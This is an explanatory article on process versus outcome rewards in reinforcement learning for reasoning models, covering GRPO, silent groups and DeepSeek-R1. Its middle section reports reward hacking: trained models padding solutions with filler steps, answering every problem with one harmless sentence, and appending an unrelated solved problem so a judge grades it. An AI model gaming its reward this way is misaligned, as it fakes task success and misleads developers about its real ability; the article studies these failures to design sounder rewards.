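# Combining process rewards with outcome correctness when training language models to reason

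## Outcome rewards, process rewards and the training algorithm that uses them

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes answers to problems, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where the model writes out its steps before giving an answer. The score can depend on the final answer, the quality of the steps, or both. Scoring individual steps provides far more information than checking only the final answer, but the step scores usually come from another model, whose mistakes training can exploit. Combining the two is attractive because a check on the final answer is hard to exploit.

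A trajectory is one complete sampled solution, from the first reasoning step to the final answer. A verifier is a program that checks the final result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual kinds, which match an answer against a known solution, run code against unit tests, or check constraints such as formatting. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, and is usually 1 or 0. A process reward is based on ratings of the intermediate steps.

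Two kinds of learned model can stand in for these checks, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question and a whole response, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and outputs the probability that this next step is correct. An ORM therefore only estimates whether the answer is correct, while a verifier checks it directly. Several older experiments compare PRMs with ORMs but not with verifiers, so they can't establish how PRMs compare with verifiers.

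Take a short problem. A farmer packs 6 rows of 4 eggs, 5 eggs break, and she sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn? The right answer is 38 dollars. Suppose a model writes this instead (the process scores are made up for illustration):

| Step | Text | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 4 = 24 eggs | 0.96 | |
| 2 | 24 − 5 = 18 eggs left | 0.06 | |
| 3 | 18 × 2 = 36 dollars | 0.30 | |
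| Final answer | 36 | | 0 |

The outcome reward is 0, the same as gibberish would get. The process scores locate the error in step 2. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a step label can mean either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. Step 3 does well by the first meaning but badly by the second, because its multiplication is right but starts from a wrong number.

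### Where process scores come from

Human labellers are the most direct source of step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the team's current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

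The resulting PRM was good at picking correct solutions. A fixed model wrote many attempts at each of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the attempt the PRM scored highest had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per problem to pick from, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time and an ORM 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to easier credit assignment, which means deciding which steps of a trajectory deserve the reward or the blame. The labels used to train an ORM mark a long solution as wrong without showing where the error is, so the ORM has to learn to locate it.

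But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, which leaves a big gap for anyone who wants to use a PRM as a reward. Picking among attempts from a fixed model puts limited optimization pressure on the PRM, while training moves the model towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that the PRM's labels never covered.

Human labels are also expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and let a second model, the completer, finish the problem N times. There are then two ways to compute the label:

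- Hard label: 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0.
- Soft label: the number of continuations that reach the correct answer, divided by N.

In step 2 of the egg problem with N = 8, seven continuations might keep the wrong 18 while one corrects it and reaches 38. The soft label is then 1/8, which seems fair, but the hard label is 1, so a wrong step enters the training data as a good one. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4. Accuracy fell as N grew, which they attributed to false positives. They used hard labels anyway, because these fit ordinary language-model training and the resulting PRMs performed about as well as those trained on soft labels. At N = 8, labelling a six-step solution also requires 48 extra continuations.

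Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Math-Shepherd trained a language model against its PRM. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore did about two points better than the ORM, which is only a learned estimate of whether the answer is correct. The experiment did not compare them with rewards from a verifier.

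The remaining source is a language model acting as a judge, which reads the solution and writes a critique that ends in a verdict. Liu and colleagues find that these generative judges are typically better at selecting answers than number-only reward models built on the same base model, though they are slower and cost more to run.

### GRPO, step by step

Scores do nothing until an algorithm turns them into changes to the model. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well a trajectory should do. GRPO drops that network and compares trajectories with one another:

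1. **Sample.** The model writes G trajectories for the same prompt. These form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64; several newer experiments use 8.
2. **Score.** Trajectory i receives a reward r_i.
3. **Subtract the mean** reward of the group.
4. **Divide by the standard deviation** of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).
5. **Update.** The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

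In the last step, clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy.

If one trajectory in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct trajectory gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

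Mroueh gives the general form for 0/1 rewards. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct trajectory gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer result gets the larger advantage in magnitude. In a group of eight, a single success gets +2.65. If seven succeed, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of favouring prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because their answers vary little in correctness. The effect looks modest in a simulated run from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), where such prompts accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's total update, against 14.3% for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division.

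The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Giving a correct answer a reward of 2 instead of 1 changes nothing, and neither does adding the same bonus to every trajectory in the group. Only differences within the group matter, and GRPO rescales small differences to the same standard size as large ones. This is fairly harmless with 0/1 rewards, but less so with scores from a fallible judge.

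### Silent groups

If all G trajectories earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and so is every advantage. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Sampling such a group takes as much compute as sampling any other, but the model learns nothing from the reward.

How often does this happen? Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p and the attempts are independent. All G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a silent group is

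p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the second term is 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66 and the first is negligible. About 66% of groups on such a prompt are all-wrong. The formula gives these values elsewhere:

| Chance of solving the prompt | Silent groups, G = 8 | Silent groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 4% |

Larger groups help a lot but require eight times as much sampling. They help least on the hardest prompts, which are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn.

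*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero-variance groups in 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps logged in an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with G = 8. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. This rise is expected, because mixed groups become all-correct as a model masters its prompts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of its training. The simulated run mentioned above showed the same rise and matched the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but a close match was almost guaranteed because the simulated prompts had known success probabilities.

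All-wrong groups look worse than all-correct groups, which waste computation but come from prompts the model can already solve. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found that relative performance was lower when the share of all-wrong problems was larger (r = −0.86). I would not infer the direction of causation from this correlation, since a weaker model naturally fails more problems outright.

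*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, advises developers to log the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other metrics still look healthy. A common response is to discard these groups. DAPO, another GRPO variant, does this after sampling and fills the batch with new prompts (*Selective Rollout*, 2026). This keeps the batch useful, but the model still learns nothing from the failed attempts. A process reward could help it learn from them, because a PRM can rank four wrong solutions that a verifier scores identically.

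### One advantage for the whole solution

Mixed groups have a different problem, because GRPO with an outcome reward assigns a trajectory's advantage to every token in it. If the egg solution is in the group of four above, all of its tokens get −0.58, so the correct multiplication in step 1 receives the same penalty as the error in step 2. In a successful trajectory, a detour or a false statement that didn't affect the answer gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. This partly averages out because good steps appear more often in correct solutions, but only over many samples.

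*DeepSeekMath* also defined a version for process rewards. It pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If the pooled scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the scores of the three egg steps normalise to +1.2, −1.8 and −1.0. Tokens in step 1 get the sum of all three, −1.6, while those in step 2 get −2.8 and those in step 3 get −1.0.

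The slip now gets the heaviest penalty, as intended. Step 1 still comes out negative because the scores of later steps count toward its own. Dense scores make credit assignment more precise but not exact, and the result depends on both how the algorithm adds them up and how good the PRM is.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving at the task it is meant to measure. It can happen even with verifiers. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models hacked verifiable formatting constraints when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak. Still, a program that only compares two numbers, such as 36 and 38, is hard to hack.

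A process reward model (PRM) leaves more room for gaming than an exact check of the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a PRM a learned verifier and argues that it reintroduces, at the step level, the vulnerability to gaming that exact checks had removed at the outcome level. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that PRMs learn from imperfect labels, so their scores contain systematic errors that a model trained directly on those scores can find and exploit. Experiments have measured this exploitation in models trained on process scores alone.

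A PRM can fall behind the model it scores, even without outright reward hacking. In *Math-Shepherd*, choosing among 256 Mistral-7B solutions by PRM score beat a majority vote before reinforcement learning, 37.3% to 35.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. After reinforcement learning with a PRM built by the same method, the majority vote did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. The model had improved, so this isn't strictly reward hacking. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* tried to keep its reward model current by continuing to train it on fresh samples, mixed with 10% of older data.

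GRPO's normalisation can amplify a judge's small errors. If all four solutions in a group are wrong, the verifier alone would produce no update. But suppose their average process scores are 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42, and those averages serve as the rewards. The advantages are then −1, +1, −1 and +1, so training reinforces two wrong solutions at full strength because of a 0.02 difference that may be pure noise.

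### An early comparison, and what it left open

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which explains why people kept wanting both. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and trained on those with the right final answer, over several rounds. In the process version, it learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Human raters then checked only the solutions with correct final answers for reasoning errors.

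| Measure | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer error, majority vote | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Final-answer error, ORM picks the solution | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning error, majority vote | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning error, ORM picks the solution | 12.4% | 4.4% |

The models had nearly equal final-answer accuracy but differed in how often their reasoning was wrong. One solution from the outcome-trained model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". A verifier that checks only the final answer gives this solution full reward. The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on an error, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

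The table also has bigger limits as evidence about process rewards. Its process arm imitated human solutions and received no step rewards. When Uesato and colleagues trained against reward models, a PRM and an ORM gave almost the same final-answer error (12.9% and 12.7%) and reasoning error (3.8% and 3.4%). Their ORM had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions matched human step labels more often than the final-answer labels it had trained on (85% against 77%). They also warned that mathematics is a favorable case for outcome rewards, because wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer there but need not elsewhere. The work also predates GRPO. By early 2024, *DeepSeekMath*'s 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K with a single answer per problem, a lower error rate than their best system achieved with 96 tries.

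More recently, Liu and colleagues concluded that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome reward models (ORMs) at selecting answers, but that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking. A hybrid reward combines process scores with outcome correctness. It is meant to keep the information about individual steps while using the outcome verifier to limit the harm from inaccurate process scores. Whether it succeeds depends on which trajectories receive process reward and in what form.

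## Training on process scores alone: how models exploit them

Training a model on PRM scores alone teaches it to write whatever raises those scores, whether or not its answers are correct. This can happen because the PRM misjudges steps or because of flaws in the formula that turns step scores into a reward. The formula was the main problem in the first detailed study.

### Paid by the step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned reward models add anything when a verifier is already available. They used PPO to train Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct model on mathematics problems. Every run also rewarded correct final answers, so this was not strictly training on process scores alone. But the process reward was so easy to increase that it outweighed the reward for correctness.

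Their PRM used Math-Shepherd's hard labels, with eight continuations per step. Apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the reward for a trajectory was

5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the sum of the step scores.

PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so in this sum an extra step can add reward but never subtract it. In the egg problem, a correct three-step solution might get step scores of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, which with the 5 for the right answer makes 7.85. The wrong solution, with 0.96, 0.06 and 0.30, gets 1.32. But if the wrong solution repeats its first line, "6 × 4 = 24 eggs", seven more times at 0.96 each, it gets 8.04 and beats the correct one. Even 55 lines of filler at 0.12 each would be enough. The correct solution could be padded too, but that only makes things worse, because the 5 for a right answer is added only once and there is no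 limit to the reward from padding.

The model quickly learned to raise its total score by adding steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96, and then added steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Even "ready" and "nothing" earned 0.12 and 0.13. The trajectory received a total of 146.42 without solving the problem.

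Training with the verifier reward alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With process scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and it fell further later. Adding an outcome reward model (ORM) instead made almost no difference (30.57% against 30.58%), which makes sense, since an ORM only estimates the correctness that the verifier checks directly.

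Simple fixes also failed. Gao and colleagues built padded solutions by hand and scored them with two common remedies. With a fixed penalty per step, solutions padded with nonsense or repeated steps still scored higher than the original. Dividing the score by the number of steps failed when the padding repeated the last sentence enough times. Normalising the scores as *DeepSeekMath* does only delayed the collapse in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

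### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, and both limit how much a trajectory can collect.

*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero, giving min(score − η, 0). A step therefore gets a penalty if it scores below η and zero reward otherwise.

*Delta* rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the verifier already scores the ending.

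Here is what they do to the wrong egg solution, with η set to 0.9 for illustration:

| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta | Delta, summed from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.84 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Under Clip, repeating the first line adds zero each time, and a filler step scored 0.12 subtracts 0.78. Under Delta, the middle scores cancel, so the whole trajectory gets its first step's score, 0.96, no matter how many steps follow. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, which cancels down to the step's own score. A low score for step 2 therefore doesn't reduce the credit for step 1, whereas it does in the *DeepSeekMath* version. Some later methods that derive step rewards from outcomes rely on the same cancellation.

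Clip also has a weakness, at least in theory. Because it can only subtract reward, a solution with no steps would get the highest possible process reward. Only the reward for a correct answer gives the model an incentive to write anything.

The results on MATH for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model are below. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

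| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Verifier only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Verifier + raw process scores (after one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Verifier + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Verifier + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Verifier + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The repairs clearly stop the collapse, but the process scores may not add much after that. With greedy decoding, the best version beats the plain verifier by only 0.86 points, and on five other Qwen models the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.68 points. The sampled results look better, with gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points on all five. These are single figures without error ranges, so I would not put much weight on the greedy differences.

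### Averages can be padded too

If a sum pays for extra steps, why not take the average? Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, work out what happens. Start with k steps that have an average score of r, and append m steps with an average score of u. The overall average changes by

m/(k + m) × (u − r).

Padding therefore raises the average whenever it scores above the average of the existing steps. The wrong egg solution averages 0.44, but adding seven more copies of its first line raises that to 0.80. Its minimum step score stays at 0.06, because adding steps can never raise a minimum.

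Shihab and Afrin tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed the answer to a wrong one and searched for edits that raised the score anyway. When they averaged the step scores, they found 44 such edits, most of which added fluent "verification" steps around the wrong answer. The largest increase was 0.294. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one such edit. On harder problems from MATH, using the lowest score reduced the number of edits less, from 41 to 19, but the largest increase was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the average.

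In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) padded solutions with redundant steps that left the answer unchanged. The padding raised the same PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions.

Researchers made those edits, but models also find such tricks during training. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a judge that marks each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. When one reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct, the model began splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps that were easy to get right. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model packed entire solutions into a single step. So the formula alone could push the model towards very long or very short solutions.

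Padding can also use up the time available for the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, a 2026 study of video-editing agents, a fixed-weight process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. With this process reward, 44.1% of attempts reached the task limit before delivering a result, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score on three of the four task types back to 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome-only training.

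*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward when the judge flags circular reasoning that never reaches the right answer. Another remedy is to change how rewards are combined. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that summing rewards is a primary cause of PRM hacking, and that crediting a solution by the minimum of its future rewards substantially reduces the problem.

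### High scores, almost no right answers

A bounded formula doesn't help much if the judge itself is wrong. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and used PRM scores as the only reward. The training problems came from the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition with 30 problems a year. They ran the experiment with two PRMs:

- Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of eventually succeeding, so the reward was its score for the last step.
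- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

Neither rule adds up steps, so length as such earned nothing.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never got past 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is excellent. Penalty-only rewards have the same weakness, but here there was no reward for a correct answer to counter it.

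The Skywork run produced elaborate solutions that were almost all wrong. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the higher score came from style. If the gain came from better reasoning, the rewording should not have changed the scores.

| Solutions | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
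| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395 and rewording removed 0.169 of it, or 43%. That is the share they attribute to style.

The other 57% survived rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy was still close to zero, so the 57% must include plenty of wrong mathematics that the PRM scores highly.

The 43% estimate also depends on rewording alone not affecting scores. There is decent evidence for this, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only about 0.02 on average, but that test used the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. The comparison behind the 43% also lacks reworded solutions from the untrained model, which would have shown whether the smaller PRM gives lower scores to any reworded solution. I'd treat 43% as a rough estimate for one PRM.

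The difficulty of the problems also limits what the result shows. An accuracy of 3–4% on AIME is about one problem in 30. At a 3% success rate, about 78% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, so a verifier reward would have taught this model little either. The experiment shows that process scores can approach their maximum with almost no right answers, but not how much training on them would reduce accuracy on problems the model can realistically solve.

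Tiwari and colleagues also got high scores for flawed reasoning by attacking the PRMs' inputs directly, although which attacks worked varied by PRM.

### Process-only training that held up

Not every judge fails like this. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same set of solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other learned without labels, from the base model's probabilities for where the first error was. They then used each PRM as a training reward, with the same minimum-based credit.

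With the labelled PRM, training collapsed in under 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unlabelled PRM, both runs finished with no visible hacking, and both models did better on MATH-500 than with a verifier reward:

| Model | Verifier only | Unlabelled PRM only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 73.5% |

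Training a third model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, ended in reward hacking with either PRM. With a verifier reward added on 10% of the problems, training with the labelled PRM still led to hacking before the end for at least one random seed.

The two PRMs had looked equally good beforehand. When each picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.0% with the labelled PRM and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. Gadetsky and colleagues looked for the source of the later difference and say they have not fully explained it.

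Rahman and colleagues report another success with process scores alone. Their best judge, also a 14-billion-parameter model, writes out its reasoning about each step before it gives a verdict. The model trained with that verdict as its only reward averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained with a verifier. The judge-trained model scored higher on all six, though its lead on each of the two AIME sets was a single problem.

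This worked only with strict format rules that required exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without them, the model learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to almost zero.

### What a robustness audit can certify

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the difference between a robust PRM and a fragile one, so developers need to test robustness directly. Shihab and Afrin's procedure sorts possible edits into 25 cells by type and strength, and searches for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. It then fine-tunes the PRM on these edits and searches again.

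Suppose this repairs a share ρ of the cells, so that no edit in them raises the score by more than ε. Let U be the largest increase still possible in the other cells. Then the average over all cells of the worst increase in each is at most

ρε + (1 − ρ)U,

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can exceed ε. But ρ puts no limit on U. The audit might have covered nearly everything and missed the one cell that matters.

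Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on a simulated grid of 576 cells whose true severities they knew. After they repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining cell was still 0.616 times as severe as the original worst, although the formula puts the average severity at no more than 0.04. That low average is reassuring if the PRM only grades ordinary solutions. During training, the worst remaining cell is the greater concern, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest.

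A worst-case guarantee also requires that every possible attack lie within a known distance d of one already tested, and that severity change by at most L per unit of distance. The worst case is then at most ε + L × d. These quantities are very hard to establish for free text. Shihab and Afrin use estimates for the Qwen PRM and state that the result is not a certified bound.

The repairs made the PRM less vulnerable to attack. On 54 problems not used in the repair, the number with a successful attack fell from 8 to between 2 and 4. The largest score increase from an attack fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half the original increase. The repaired PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

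Repairing the PRM with randomly chosen attacks worked just as well, so the search is useful for auditing rather than for producing better training data. All the exploits available for the repair were fake verification steps. Nobody trained a model against the repaired PRM, which would be the most important test.

### Three faults, and which ones a better PRM would fix

These failures have three different causes, and improving the PRM deals properly with only one of them.

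**The PRM gives high scores to fluent but wrong solutions.** In the Skywork run, such solutions scored above 0.8. A better PRM would fix this, almost by definition, but it is hard to tell which PRM is better because accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor predictor of how well a PRM resists exploitation during training.

**The aggregation rule rewards length.** A more accurate PRM would not fix this. "6 × 4 = 24" is true every time the model writes it, so a perfect judge of correctness would give it a 1 every time, and padding would earn slightly more than it does now. A PRM that scored progress instead of correctness would help with plain repetition, but changing the formula is simpler. Similarly, a perfect error detector would find nothing wrong with the one-sentence answer to every AIME problem, because the rule doesn't check whether the model has solved anything.

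**The policy (the model in training) moves away from the judge's training data.** In the rewording test, scores barely changed on ordinary solutions but fell sharply on the trained model's, which hints at this shift. A better PRM can delay the problem, and the unlabelled PRM got through whole training runs without visible problems. But a fixed PRM cannot stay accurate indefinitely while the model keeps changing. Rahman and colleagues suggest updating the judge alongside the model, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method, Cooper, that does this. Phasing out the process reward early, as in the video-editing experiment, avoids some of the exposure to this problem.

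A verifier would reject both the one-sentence answer and the appended problem, since neither gives the right result. But adding a verifier to the reward is not enough. Gao and colleagues already had one, and a right answer earned only 5 points when padding could earn 146.

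## DeepSeek-R1 and the case for rewarding only the outcome

Leaving out process scores is the surest way to stop a model from exploiting them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeek-R1* at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO. The results were good enough that anyone proposing a process reward now has to explain what it adds.

### Training without a PRM

DeepSeek used GRPO, with groups of 16, to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had not undergone the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, both rule-based. The accuracy reward used an answer matcher for mathematics and test cases for code. The format reward checked that the model put its reasoning inside the designated tags, but neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

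Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model when DeepSeek published in January 2025, scored 79.2%. On the hardest level of MATH, R1-Zero went from about 55% to 90%. It also learned to check and revise its work without any reward for doing so. Its solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

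*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps. Models hack them during large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process. The reward model DeepSeek later trained for helpfulness illustrates how much compute this can take, since it used the same architecture as the model it scored.

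Splitting solutions into steps and labelling them is also difficult in practice. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, note that if a solution has no marked steps, developers have to split it with a heuristic, such as cutting wherever the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Someone then has to label the pieces, and R1-Zero's solutions could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Sullivan and Koller say that labelling costs and reward hacking have limited the use of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning.

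A PRM might also limit what a model explores. The DeepSeek team skipped example solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would have this effect, and the same worry applies to a judge trained on human ideas of a good step. Suppose a model writes 24 − 5 = 18 in the egg problem, then corrects it to 19 and reaches 38. A verifier would give this solution full reward. A PRM that looks for the first error would give it almost nothing if the reward were the lowest step score, which would penalise the kind of self-correction that R1-Zero developed.

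R1-Zero shows that a PRM is unnecessary with a strong base model, hard problems, a reliable verifier and a great deal of compute. DeepSeek did not report an otherwise identical run with a PRM, so we can't tell from this result whether one would have helped. The one case of reward hacking that *DeepSeek-R1* documents involves the helpfulness model, not a PRM. The helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. The evidence against PRMs in particular comes from experiments like those of Gao and Tiwari and their colleagues.

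The finished model, R1, was also trained on more than outcomes. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward depends on the reasoning text, but it only counts words. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent but made the model's coding slightly worse.

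Another reason not to grade the reasoning is that people can read it to see how a model reached its answer. If a grader scores that text, training favours reasoning that scores well, and the text becomes weaker evidence of what actually produced the answer. A more accurate PRM would not remove this concern. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well.

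### The step values hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO can give different steps in a trajectory different credit even when only the outcome is rewarded. When several trajectories in a group begin with the same text, their advantages combine into a separate value for that shared beginning. This partly answers the usual complaint that outcome rewards give every step the same credit.

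Here are four attempts at the egg problem:

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 | 1 |
| B | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 36 | 0 |
| C | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 18 | 18 × 2 = 36 | 0 |
| D | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 |

As before, the correct trajectory gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. But A, B and C start with the same line, so the model assigns that line the same probability in all three, and the update adds their advantages to get 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = +0.58. The correct multiplication therefore becomes more likely, even though two of the three solutions containing it failed.

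The same total comes from treating the line as a step with its own reward. Its value is the average outcome of the trajectories that begin with it, here 1/3. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives +0.19, and three copies make +0.58. Treating each line as a single unit, the whole tree works out like this:

| Step | Found in | Average outcome | Advantage per copy | Total |
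|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24 | A, B, C | 1/3 | +0.19 | +0.58 |
| 24 − 5 = 19 | A, B | 1/2 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| 19 × 2 = 38 | A | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 19 × 2 = 36 | B | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 24 − 5 = 18 | C | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

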